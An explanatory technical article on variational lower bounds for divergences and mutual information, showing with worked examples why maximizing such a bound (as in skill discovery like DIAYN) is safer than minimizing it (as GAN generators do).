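# Maximizing versus minimizing a variational lower bound on a divergence

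## Divergences and the lower bounds that critics provide

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Machine-learning researchers use divergences as training objectives. For example, a model that generates pictures of faces succeeds to the extent that the distribution of its pictures is close to the distribution of real photographs. In most such problems, researchers don't know either distribution and only have samples from each.

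A common way around this is to train a neural network, the critic, to score every sample, and then combine the average scores on the two sets of samples into one number. With the right formula, that number never exceeds the true divergence, as long as the averages are exact. Such a formula is called a variational lower bound, "variational" because one varies a function (the critic) to find the highest value. Researchers have trained some systems to raise this number and others to lower it. Both approaches rely on the same inequality, but it guarantees more when the number is being raised than when it is being lowered.

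### KL, f-divergences and Jensen–Shannon

The best-known divergence carries the names of Kullback and Leibler. If P and Q have densities p and q, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx ,$$

which is the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of the density ratio p/q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a source P that emits the letter A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and a source Q that emits each letter half the time. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.193 nats. Swapping the two gives 0.223, so KL is not symmetric. It also has no upper limit: if P sometimes produces something that Q never produces, KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

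KL belongs to a family, the f-divergences, whose members differ only in the choice of a function f:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[f(p/q)\big].$$

An f-divergence is the average of f(p/q) over samples from Q. The function f must be convex (curved upward) and satisfy f(1) = 0, so that identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Convexity keeps the divergence from going negative, because the average of p/q under Q is 1 and so the average of f(p/q) is at least f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(P‖Q), and −log u gives KL with its arguments swapped. The choice of f matters little unless P and Q are far apart. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020) shows that every f-divergence between nearby distributions is approximately the KL divergence times a constant, f″(1).

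The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) compares each distribution with their equal mixture, M = ½P + ½Q:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

JS is symmetric in P and Q, and it stays finite because M covers everything that P or Q can produce. For the two letter sources, JS is 0.051 nats. If P and Q have no outcome in common, p is twice the mixture density wherever P puts its samples, and q is twice the mixture density wherever Q does, so both KL terms equal log 2. JS then takes its maximum value, log 2, or about 0.693 nats; its minimum is 0. JS is also an f-divergence, with f(u) = ½[u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2)]. Its scale varies between papers, because some authors drop the ½ and so work with 2·JS, and Shannon's version is 4·JS.

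### Why samples do not yield a divergence

Each of these formulas requires the ratio p(x)/q(x) at every point x, but a sample doesn't directly give the density at the point drawn. With two letters, we can estimate the probabilities by counting. This fails when the number of possible values is large. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so in a collection of 60,000, almost every picture that appears will appear only once, and all other possible pictures will have a count of zero.

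Even the generator's density is usually unavailable. A generator turns random noise into a sample by passing it through a network. Thickstun explains in the lecture notes *Generative Adversarial Nets* that computing the density at a point x requires finding the noise that the network maps to x, and then the factor by which the network stretches or squeezes space around it. For a rich network, both are very hard to compute. So one can draw as many samples as one likes from a generator without knowing their densities.

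Another idea is to fit a smooth density to the samples and use that density in the formula. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, used a similar method to evaluate models of handwritten digits. They drew about 16,000 images from each model, fitted a density, and computed how probable real test digits were under it. Repeating the procedure changed the result by up to 50 nats, while only 13 nats separated their two best-scoring models. They attributed this variation to the data having 784 dimensions, which would require far more samples than anyone could feasibly draw.

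Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, took a different route. They left the densities alone and looked for an expression that involves only averages over samples, and whose largest possible value is the divergence. Most of the critics in use today descend from their estimator. (The question of how much data such comparisons need is still open to new work: Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, analyse how many samples it takes to tell two distributions apart at a given JS.)

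### The bound and its best critic

The derivation needs one fact about convex functions: the graph of f lies on or above each of its tangent lines. A line with slope t that touches the graph from below has the equation tu − f\*(t), where

$$f^*(t)=\sup_u\,\{\,ut-f(u)\,\}$$

is the convex conjugate of f. The conjugate simply records how far down the line has to start in order to touch the graph without crossing it. For every u and every slope t, then,

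$$f(u)\;\ge\;tu-f^*(t),$$

with equality when t is the slope of f at u, that is, t = f′(u). For KL the calculation is short. With f(u) = u log u, the expression ut − u log u is largest at u = exp(t−1), and its value there is exp(t−1), so f\*(t) = exp(t−1).

Now let u be the density ratio at a point x, and pick a slope for that point. Call the slope T(x). The function T, which assigns a slope to every x, is the critic. Multiplying the inequality by q(x) gives

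$$q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)\;\ge\;T(x)\,p(x)-f^*(T(x))\,q(x),$$

and integrating over x turns the left side into the divergence and the right side into two averages:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_P[T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f^*(T(x))].$$

The right side no longer contains the density ratio. Shannon attributes this to the tangent line being straight. The line's sloped part contributes an average over P and its constant part an average over Q, and both can be estimated from samples. The argument holds for any function T whose values stay where f\* is finite, even if T is a poor critic.

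Equality holds when the critic picks the right slope everywhere, which means

$$T^*(x)=f'\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

The best critic is therefore a transformation of the density ratio p/q, so finding it gives both the ratio and the divergence. The table gives the components of the bound for some common divergences, as Nowozin and colleagues list them.

| Divergence | f(u) | f\*(t) | Best critic T\* |
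|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | u log u | exp(t−1) | 1 + log(p/q) |
| KL(Q‖P) | −log u | −1 − log(−t) | −q/p |
| Pearson χ² | (u−1)² | t²/4 + t | 2(p/q − 1) |
| 2·JS | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | −log(2 − exp t) | log(2p/(p+q)) |

For the KL divergence between the two letter sources, the best critic scores A at 1.47 and B at 0.08, and its bound equals the true divergence of 0.193 nats. A critic that scores A above B by too little, with 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, gives a bound of 0.100 nats. A critic that outputs 1 for both letters gives a bound of zero.

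Nguyen and colleagues replaced the two expectations with sample averages and searched for the best function within a fixed class. The class had to be rich enough to contain the true density ratio but small enough for a finite sample to identify a member of it. Their functions came from kernel methods, which make the search a convex problem with a single best value. With a neural-network critic, the problem is no longer convex. Shannon lists three possible problems: the network may be unable to represent T\*, gradient training may stop at a local optimum, and the critic may overfit a limited sample. The first two leave a valid bound that is too low. Overfitting can invalidate the bound, because the inequality holds for exact expectations, not for averages over the samples on which the critic trained.

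### The critic in a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, reached a bound of this type from another direction. Their generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator with a critic, which the GAN literature calls the discriminator. The critic outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, the probability it assigns to x being a real data point and not a product of the generator. Write P for the data and Q for the generator's distribution. The critic's score is

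$$V(D)=\mathbb{E}_P[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_Q[\log(1-D(x))].$$

At a single point x the contribution is p log D + q log(1−D). Its derivative in D is p/D − q/(1−D), which is zero at

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Where real data are three times as dense as generated samples, the best critic outputs 3/4, and where the densities match it outputs 1/2. To find the score this critic earns, note that p + q is twice the mixture density m. So log D\* equals log(p/m) − log 2, and log(1−D\*) equals log(q/m) − log 2. Averaging the first over P and the second over Q gives

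$$V(D^*)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)-2\log 2=2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)-\log 4 .$$

No critic scores higher than D\*, so every critic gives a lower bound on JS, namely ½(V(D) + log 4). In the letter example, the best critic outputs 0.615 on A and 0.286 on B, and its bound equals the true JS of 0.051 nats. Outputs of 0.55 and 0.45 give a bound of 0.025. An overconfident critic with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 gives −0.181, which is valid but uninformative because JS is never negative.

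The general inequality gives the same score when T = log D and f(u) = u log u − (u+1) log(u+1), whose conjugate is −log(1 − exp t). The offset arises because f(1) = −log 4, whereas an f-divergence requires f(1) = 0.

Nowozin and colleagues drew the general lesson. If the GAN score is one instance of Nguyen and colleagues' bound, then a designer can pick any f-divergence and train a generator with it. Let θ be the generator's parameters and ω the critic's. The f-GAN objective is

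$$\min_\theta\,\max_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_P[T_\omega(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q_\theta}[f^*(T_\omega(x))].$$

This is a minimax problem, in which one player minimizes a value over its parameters and another maximizes the same value over its own. A final layer restricts the critic's outputs to values where f\* is finite.

They tested it on a case small enough to check by numerical integration, fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, with a critic of two hidden layers of 64 units. The minimum KL divergence from that mixture for any Gaussian is 0.2831 nats, but the critic's score at the end of training was 0.2801. For the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of KL in both directions, the minimum was 0.5705 and the score was 0.5151. The fitted Gaussian's true divergence cannot be smaller than the minimum, so the score understated it in both runs, slightly for KL and by about a tenth for Jeffreys.

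### JS as information about a coin

D(x) is a guess about whether x came from P or Q, and this gives JS a second meaning. Suppose we toss a fair coin Y, then draw a sample X from P on heads or from Q on tails. JS measures how much X reveals about Y.

The standard measure is the mutual information I(X;Y), the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the product of their marginals. It also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of the coin before the sample is seen and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. Equivalently, it is the average, over the two faces of the coin, of the KL divergence from the distribution of X given that face to the distribution of X overall. X follows P given heads, Q given tails, and the mixture M overall, so this average is ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), which is JS. The unsigned notes *Jensen-Shannon and the Mutual Information*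 use two urns of coloured balls to illustrate this, which makes it easy to see why JS cannot exceed log 2. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, and no ball can remove more uncertainty about the coin than that. If the urns share no colour, a single ball removes all of it.

This turns the bound into something familiar to anyone who has trained a classifier. Let a classifier predict the coin from the sample, and let L be its log loss: the average of −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Even a perfect classifier cannot get its log loss below the uncertainty that remains, so L ≥ H(Y|X), and

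$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\log 2-H(Y|X)\;\ge\;\log 2-L .$$

If the classifier is the GAN critic, then L is −V(D)/2, and the bound is the one derived above. A log loss of 0.60 nats on an even mix of the two sources means that JS is at least 0.093 nats. A loss of 0.693, which a classifier gets by always assigning probability 1/2 to each source, gives only the trivial bound JS ≥ 0. P and Q may be identical, or the classifier may be poor.

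*Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler Divergences* applies the same observation to pairs of variables. A classifier learns to distinguish pairs drawn together from pairs drawn separately, and minimizing its cross-entropy recovers a known lower bound on the JS divergence between the two distributions of pairs. The paper then derives a lower bound on KL in terms of JS, so a larger JS implies a higher lower bound on the mutual information.

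### The Barber–Agakov bound

The coin is the simplest case of a bound that Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, proposed in 2003 for the study of noisy channels. Let Z be some quantity of interest and S an observation that may carry information about it. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z;S)=H(Z)-H(Z|S)=H(Z)+\mathbb{E}[\log p(z|s)],$$

where p(z|s) is the true probability of z given the observation. Usually nobody can compute p(z|s), so one trains a network q(z|s) to guess z from s. For each s the KL divergence from the true conditional distribution to the network's guess is at least zero, which is the same as saying that the average of log p(z|s) is at least the average of log q(z|s). Hence

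$$I(Z;S)\;\ge\;H(Z)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(z|s)],$$

with equality when the network's guesses match the true probabilities. Put the coin in place of Z and the sample in place of S, and H(Z) becomes log 2, q becomes the classifier, and the bound on JS returns. The network q plays the critic's part here.

Evaluating the bound requires the entropy H(Z). Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that this entropy is often unknown, though the bound can still be used to compare how much two different observations reveal about the same Z. H(Z) is known when the experimenter chooses the distribution of Z. For example, if she picks one of eight labels uniformly at random, H(Z) is log 8, or 2.08 nats. If the network's average log probability for the correct label is −0.5, the observation carries at least 1.58 nats of information about the label.

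Barber and Agakov used the bound to design codes. In one experiment, they compressed 196-pixel images of the digits 1 and 8 into seven noisy binary units, training the encoder together with the network that reconstructed the image. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the same bound to agents acting in an environment. Here Z is a sequence of actions, S is the final state, and a network predicts the actions from the starting and final states. The method estimates averages from the agent's own experience, so it doesn't need to evaluate the environment's transition probabilities.

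### Raising the bound and lowering it

All of these methods train the critic to maximize the lower bound, because for fixed P and Q a higher bound is a better estimate of the divergence. The methods differ in what they do with P and Q.

Some methods adjust the distributions to raise the bound further. Barber and Agakov alternate between improving the guessing network and improving the encoder, and both steps raise the bound. Poole and colleagues note that training a representation to keep as much information about the data as possible also optimizes every parameter for the same objective, unlike training a GAN. An agent also raises the bound this way if its reward is the bound and its policy (its rule for choosing actions) determines which states the critic receives.

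Other methods adjust a distribution to lower the bound. In the GAN and f-GAN objectives, the generator does this. Training updates the critic's parameters to increase the score and the generator's parameters to decrease it, with the aim of bringing Q closer to P.

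## Why the direction of optimization matters

Changing a distribution to move the bound affects two quantities at once: the true divergence, and the distance between that divergence and the bound. Let θ be the parameters that control one of the distributions, whether they belong to a generator or to a policy. Write D(θ) for the true divergence and L(θ,T) for the lower bound that a critic T provides. (L now denotes the bound, no longer a classifier's log loss.) Then

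$$D(\theta)=L(\theta,T)+\mathrm{gap}(\theta,T),\qquad \mathrm{gap}(\theta,T)\ge 0 .$$

This restates the definition of the gap. It is useful because an optimizer can compute L but not D or the gap. When L falls by 0.1, D may have fallen by 0.1 while the gap stayed the same, the gap may have grown by 0.1 with D unchanged, or D may have risen by 0.4 while the gap grew by 0.5. A rise in L is also ambiguous, but less so, because the gap cannot shrink below zero.

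### What the gap measures

For an f-divergence, write r for the density ratio p/q. The divergence is the average of f(r) under Q, and the average of T under P equals the average of rT under Q. Subtracting the bound from the divergence therefore gives

$$\mathrm{gap}=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[f(r)+f^*(T)-rT\big].$$

At each point x, the bracket is the vertical distance, at u = r(x), between the graph of f and the tangent line whose slope is the critic's output T(x). This distance is zero where T = f′(r) and positive everywhere else.

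For KL, the formula is easier to interpret if we convert the critic's output T into the density ratio it implies, s = exp(T−1). The gap is then the average under Q of r log(r/s) − r + s. In the letter example, the critic that outputs 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B implies ratios of 1.22 and 0.82, while the true ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. The formula gives a gap of 0.093 nats, the difference between the true KL of 0.193 and that critic's bound of 0.100.

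For JS, the gap is the critic's log loss in excess of H(Y|X), the entropy that remains in the coin after one sees the sample. If d(y|x) is the probability that the critic gives to face y of the coin, this excess is

$$\mathrm{gap}=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,d(y|x)\big)\big],$$

the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the critic's. The overconfident critic of the letter example, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, has a gap of 0.232 nats, which is why its bound was −0.181 when the true JS was 0.051.

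The Barber–Agakov bound has the same kind of gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|s)\,\|\,q(z|s)\big)\big].$$

In all three cases, the gap is an average of the critic's errors over samples. Changing θ changes the critic's optimal output at each point and how often each point occurs, so the gap changes even if the critic stays fixed.

### A critic that receives one bit of two

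Suppose, for example, that each data point is a pair of independent fair bits, so each of the four possible pairs has probability 1/4. The critic receives only the first bit. The best such critic gives a bound equal to the JS divergence between the two distributions of the first bit. The table compares the data with five distributions that a generator or a policy might produce.

| Distribution produced | Bound from the first bit | True JS | Gap |
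|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits fair, as in the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit 0 with probability 0.6, second bit fair | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| First bit fair, second bit always 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| First bit always 0, second bit fair | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0 |
| Both bits always 0 | 0.216 | 0.380 | 0.165 |

(Each entry has its own rounding, so the last row is off by 0.001.)

A generator whose second bit is stuck at 0 produces only the pairs 00 and 10, each with probability 1/2. The equal mixture of generator and data has probability 3/8 on each of those pairs and 1/8 on each of the other two. KL from the data to the mixture is ½ log(2/3) + ½ log 2, or 0.144 nats, and KL from the generator to the mixture is log(4/3), or 0.288 nats. JS is their average, 0.216 nats. But the first bit is fair in both distributions, so the critic can do no better than output 1/2, and its bound is 0, the same as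 for a perfect copy of the data.

Now suppose a policy is rewarded with the bound for moving away from the data distribution. If it fixes the first bit, it scores 0.216 whatever it does with the second, because the critic's input excludes the second bit. The true JS equals the score if the second bit stays fair, rises to 0.380 if the policy fixes that bit too, and falls in between if the bit is partly biased. The policy has therefore achieved at least the divergence that its score indicates.

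### Starting from a tight bound and from a loose one

Suppose the bound is tight at the start, so that D(θ₀) = L₀. An optimizer then changes θ, perhaps along with the critic, and the bound becomes L₁. Whatever the new critic is like, D(θ₁) is at least L₁. Subtracting gives

$$D(\theta_1)-D(\theta_0)\;\ge\;L_1-L_0 .$$

If L has gone up, D has gone up by at least as much. In the example, a policy that starts as an exact copy of the data and then fixes its first bit raises the bound L by 0.216, so the divergence D rises by at least 0.216.

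The inequality still holds when L decreases, but then it only limits how far D can have fallen. D may have stayed the same or risen. For example, suppose the first bit is always 0 and the second is fair, where the bound is tight at 0.216. If the first bit is then made fair and the second is fixed at 0, the bound falls to zero, but the true JS is still 0.216.

With a loose start, the maximizer's guarantee is weaker by the size of the initial gap:

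$$D(\theta_1)-D(\theta_0)\;\ge\;(L_1-L_0)-\mathrm{gap}_0 .$$

Suppose a policy begins with a fair first bit and the second bit stuck at 0, where the gap between the divergence D and the bound L is 0.216. If it moves to a fixed first bit and a fair second bit, the divergence doesn't change, and the bound rises by 0.216 only because the gap closes. If it instead moves to a first bit that is 0 with probability 0.6 and a fair second bit, the bound rises by 0.005 while the JS divergence falls from 0.216 to 0.005. So a rising score early in training, when the critic is poor, is weak evidence that the divergence is rising. The bound's value is still informative throughout training, because D is never below L.

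The maximizer's spurious progress is also limited. Over the whole run, L can rise by at most gap₀ more than D does, because the inequality compares the current state with the starting state, however many steps lie between them. A minimizer has no such limit, because the change in D equals the change in L plus the growth of the gap, and the gap can grow at every step, up to the divergence's maximum, if it has one.

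Minimizing a bound on a divergence is safe when it is an upper bound. *Jensen-Shannon and the Mutual Information* explains that lowering an upper bound either lowers the objective or tightens the bound, whereas lowering a lower bound may lead to parameters where the objective is far from its minimum and the gap between the two is widest. Variational autoencoders maximize a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. Because KL(P‖Q) is a constant minus the average log-likelihood, this minimizes an upper bound on KL(P‖Q).

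### Regret for the maximizer and the minimizer

Besides comparing two moments in training, we can measure regret, which is how far the end result falls short of the best available one. We assume that, for every θ, training finds the best critic in a fixed class. Let L̂(θ) be the resulting bound and g(θ) = D(θ) − L̂(θ) the remaining gap.

Let a be the point where L̂ is highest and a\* the point where the true divergence is highest. Then

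$$D(a)\;\ge\;\hat L(a)\;\ge\;\hat L(a^*)\;=\;D(a^*)-g(a^*).$$

The first inequality holds because L̂ is a lower bound, and the second because a maximizes L̂. Hence

$$D(a^*)-D(a)\;\le\;g(a^*).$$

The maximizer loses at most the gap at the true optimum.

For the minimizer, let b be the point where L̂ is lowest and b\* the point where the true divergence is lowest. Then

$$D(b)\;=\;\hat L(b)+g(b)\;\le\;\hat L(b^*)+g(b)\;\le\;D(b^*)+g(b),$$

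and hence

$$D(b)-D(b^*)\;\le\;g(b).$$

The minimizer loses at most the gap at the point it chose.

The gaps in the two results have different origins. The gap g(a\*) depends on the problem and the critic class, and searching cannot increase it, whereas g(b) results from the search itself. Since L̂ = D − g, minimizing L̂ favours points with a small divergence and also points with a large gap. A more flexible generator can increase g(b) because it gives the search more candidates, including more whose faults the critic misses. Maximizing L̂ favours a large divergence and a small gap, and favouring a small gap does not weaken the guarantee.

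The two-bit example attains both limits. The best policy fixes both bits and has a gap of 0.165. A policy that fixes only the first bit has the same score and falls short of the best policy by the same 0.165. The best generator copies the data. A generator with its second bit stuck at 0 falls short of the best generator by 0.216, which equals the gap of the stuck generator.

In that comparison, the faulty generator only ties with the perfect copy. Minimization starts to favor a large gap between the bound and the true divergence when the generator cannot match the data exactly. Suppose its architecture allows only two options: a first bit that is 0 with probability 0.6 and a fair second bit, or a fair first bit and a second bit that is always 0. The bound is 0.005 for the first option and 0 for the second, so minimization selects the second, even though its true JS is 0.216 and the first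 option's is 0.005.

A maximizer with the same two options also does badly. It picks the option with the slightly biased first bit, where the JS is 0.005, over the one where the JS is 0.216. A critic this limited ranks the options wrongly for both the maximizer and the minimizer, so the regret bounds don't prove that maximizers always lose less. The maximizer still ends with a true and possibly useful result, that the JS is at least 0.005, while the minimizer's result is only that the JS is at least 0, which is always true.

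This also explains why someone who only wants to increase a divergence can often do without a good estimate of it. Poole and colleagues, in their 2019 work on mutual-information bounds, describe learning a representation by following the gradient of a lower bound with respect to the encoder's parameters, and they note that this may not require estimating the information directly. The minimizer, by contrast, needs a critic that is accurate wherever the search ends up. If the gap is below some small ε for every θ, both regrets are below ε and the direction hardly matters. (All of this assumes exact expectations.)

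### Who raised the objection

Ferenc Huszár appears to have been the first to state the problem for GANs, in a blog post of 4 August 2016, *InfoGAN: using the variational bound on mutual information (twice)*. He interpreted JS as mutual information about a coin, citing Yingzhen Li's post *GANs, mutual information, and possibly algorithm selection?*, which CreateAMind (2016) later republished. Li describes GAN training as minimizing this mutual information. Huszár pointed out that the critic provides only a lower bound on it, while minimization needs an upper bound. He offered the opinion, without measurements, that this explains some of the instability of GANs. In *InfoGAN and beyond*, Calvo Ordoñez, Nikolić and Ujváry write out the bound that the generator lowers and credit it to Huszár's post.

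Later in 2016, Poole, Alemi and colleagues made this point for f-divergences in general in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*. They wrote that the generator's objective can improve because the divergence shrinks or because the bound loosens. They added that minimizing the bound converges more slowly in practice, so few people do it. Their experiments tested how the choice of generator objective affects the diversity of generated images, so they do not show how much the bound loosens.

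In *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues (2017) worked out what the generator should do if the critic stays fixed. Only one term of the bound, −E_Q[f\*(T)], depends on the generator. If the critic's highest output is M and f\* increases with its argument, this term is lowest when every generated sample lies where T = M. The bound is then E_P[T] − f\*(M).

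The letter example shows how bad this can be. Source P supplies the data, and source Q is the initial generator. The best critic for KL scores A above B and gives a tight bound of 0.193 nats. With that critic fixed, a generator that copied the data perfectly would lower the score to −0.167, but one that emits only A would lower it further, to −0.407. Minimizing the score therefore favors the generator that emits only A, even though its KL(P‖Q) is infinite because the data contain a letter it never produces.

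Hjelm and colleagues concluded that minimizing the bound can loosen it "with no guarantee that the generator would actually improve". They noted that the usual defence is to keep training the critic alongside the generator, often for several steps per generator step. A new critic would immediately penalize the generator that emits only A.

Hjelm and colleagues ran two relevant tests. In the first, they trained an image GAN, updated its critic another 1,000 times, and then adjusted the pixels of images directly by gradient descent. Minimizing the variational lower bound produced very poor images. The loss that GAN practitioners commonly use in its place and the paper's own boundary-seeking loss both did less damage. In the second test, on small colour photographs, they updated the generator five times for every critic update. Sample quality dropped markedly, though less with the boundary-seeking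 loss. Both results fit the argument, because more optimization against the same critic gave worse pictures. But they judged the pictures by eye and did not measure the gap between the bound and the divergence. The alternative losses also use a critic, so some of the damage must come from the shape of the loss, not only from the direction of the bound.

### InfoGAN raises one bound and lowers another

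The model in the title of Huszár's post contains both directions. Chen, Duan and colleagues, in *InfoGAN*, wanted a GAN whose inputs control recognizable features of the picture, such as the style of a handwritten digit. They split the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a small code c, and they trained the generator to keep the mutual information between c and the picture high. A network q guesses the code from the picture, and mofii-notes' *InfoGAN* gives the resulting bound as

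$$L_I(G,q)=\mathbb{E}[\log q(c|x)]+H(c)\;\le\;I(c;G(z,c)).$$

This is the Barber–Agakov bound with the code as the quantity to guess and the picture as the observation. The full objective is

$$\min_{G,q}\,\max_{D}\;V(D,G)-\lambda L_I(G,q),$$

where V is the GAN critic's score, D is here the critic and not the divergence, and λ sets the weight of the information term. A generator update lowers V, which is a lower bound on 2·JS − log 4, and raises L_I, which is a lower bound on the information about the code.

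Ideally the generator would minimize 2·JS − log 4 − λI, using the true quantities. Substituting the two bounds changes this to

$$V-\lambda L_I=\big(2\,\mathrm{JS}-\log 4-\lambda I\big)-\mathrm{gap}_V+\lambda\,\mathrm{gap}_I .$$

The gaps in the two bounds enter with opposite signs, so minimizing the whole expression penalizes a loose information bound but rewards a loose GAN bound. The sum is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the ideal objective. A lower total can come from better pictures, a more informative code, a better guessing network or a larger error in the GAN critic.

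The same lower bound can be maximized or minimized, depending on how the generator uses it. *Unbiased Auxiliary Classifier GANs with MINE (2020)* gives an example of minimization in the Twin Auxiliary Classifier GAN, a model for labelled images. This model trains a classifier to recover the label from a generated image, much as InfoGAN trains a network to recover the code. Unlike InfoGAN, it trains the generator against the classifier, so the generator minimizes a lower bound on the mutual information between label and image. A drop in the classifier's score could mean that the images carry less information about the label, or that they carry it in a form the classifier cannot use.

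In InfoGAN, the mutual information between the discrete code and the picture is at least L_I and at most the code's entropy. When Calvo Ordoñez and colleagues trained the model on handwritten digits, L_I rose to this maximum of 2.3 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among ten values. At that level the bound is tight and the picture determines the code. The code may still not stand for anything a person would recognize. It did for their digits, but when they repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, they did not get the results they expected. V doesn't support a similar conclusion about picture quality, because with the best available critic, V = −log 4 both for a perfect generator and for the two-bit generator whose second bit is always 0.

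## What happens when a policy maximizes the bound

Suppose a policy with parameters θ receives the bound L(θ,T) as its reward. Training the critic T also raises L, so the policy and the critic share an objective, and the problem is a single maximization over both:

$$\max_\theta\max_T L(\theta,T)=\max_T\max_\theta L(\theta,T)=\max_{\theta,T}L(\theta,T).$$

The order of maximization doesn't matter, because all three expressions equal the maximum of L over all pairs of policy and critic. In a minimax problem the order can matter, because the score may be lower if the generator is chosen after the critic than if it is chosen before. If the critic class contains the best critic for every policy, the joint maximum equals the largest true divergence any policy can reach.

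In practice, training alternates between the two. If each step finds the exact maximum over its own parameters, then

$$L(\theta_k,T_k)\;\le\;L(\theta_{k+1},T_k)\;\le\;L(\theta_{k+1},T_{k+1}).$$

The first inequality holds because the new policy is the best one for the old critic, and the second because the new critic is the best one for the new policy. So the bound never decreases, and if the divergence has a maximum, the values of L converge.

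For example, suppose a fair coin flip assigns an agent skill 1 or skill 2, and the agent enters the left or the right room. The critic guesses the skill from the room. The mutual information between the skill and the room is the JS divergence between the two skills' room distributions.

| | Skill 1 goes left | Skill 2 goes left | Critic's probability of skill 1 in the left room | Bound | True JS |
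|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.020 |
| After a critic step | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| After a policy step | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.182 | 0.693 |
| After a critic step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

(In the right room, the critic's two probabilities are swapped.)

With exact steps, the bound never falls, but it can get stuck. If both skills start out identical and the critic outputs 1/2 everywhere, neither step helps, because every policy gets zero reward under that critic and no critic does better than 1/2 on identical skills. A small difference at the start, as in the table, is enough to avoid this. Real training takes noisy gradient steps instead of exact ones, so its score can fall.

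### Learning skills without a task

The two-room game is a small version of skill discovery, in which an agent learns a repertoire of behaviors before anyone gives it a task. The policy receives a skill label z as an extra input, alongside the state s. Training repeats four steps:

1. Sample a skill z from a distribution p(z).
2. Let the policy act with that z for an episode.
3. Train the critic q(z|s) to infer z from the states the agent visited.
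4. Reward the policy with log q(z|s) − log p(z).

The average of this reward is the Barber–Agakov bound on I(S;Z), the mutual information between states and skills. With 30 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 nats if the critic assigns every skill the same probability, log 30 ≈ 3.40 nats if it assigns the correct skill a probability of 1, and −1.20 nats if it assigns the correct skill a probability of only 0.01.

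*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) applied the bound to the state in which a skill ends. The policy, the critic and the distribution over skills were all trained to maximize it. One test was a grid world with five actions, where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after 20% of its steps. The agent had 30 skills, sampled uniformly, and learned to end different skills in different small regions of the grid.

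The earlier method from 2015 used fixed sequences of actions instead of skills. Gregor and colleagues built a second grid world to show the drawback of this. On some squares only horizontal moves are safe, and on the others only vertical moves are. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap, and a correct move sometimes leaves it where it was, so an agent that commits to a sequence in advance loses track of which kind of square it is on. In the open part of this grid, the information between action sequences and final states is therefore small and shrinks as the sequences get longer. Skills that respond to the current state reached many different squares. The maximum of the bound thus depends on what the designer lets Z control.

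Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known version, DIAYN. Its critic infers the skill from every state along the way, instead of only the last one. The method also adds a bonus for random actions, and it keeps p(z) uniform. The full objective is

$$I(S;Z)+H(A|S)-I(A;Z|S)=H(Z)-H(Z|S)+H(A|S,Z),$$

where A is the action. The last term is the bonus, which their implementation weights by 0.1. Anyone who wants a floor on the information has to leave the bonus out of the score. On simulated robots, DIAYN found ways of running, hopping and flipping without any task reward. The four-legged "ant" learned many curved walks, though none in a straight line.

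p(z) is kept uniform because a learned p(z) can concentrate on a few skills. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran variational intrinsic control, which learns p(z), on a simulated two-legged runner, it soon sampled only a handful of skills. Skills that were already easy to identify received more reward, so the learned p(z) gave them more probability, and the rest got too little practice to improve. Joint maximization removes the conflict between the players by training every parameter toward the same objective, but it does not guarantee a good optimum, and here it produced a poor set of skills.

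Eysenbach and colleagues call DIAYN a cooperative game and argue that this avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training. Their evidence is that changing the random seed made no noticeable difference to the skills. That fits the argument, but they did not train an adversarial version of the same system for comparison.

### An outdated critic still gives a floor

The critic in this loop is always somewhat out of date, because it learned from behavior that the policy has since changed. The bound still holds, because its gap is never negative for any critic, even one with random weights. In the table above, the critic that had learned from hesitant skills gave a valid but loose lower bound of 0.182 when the true value was 0.693.

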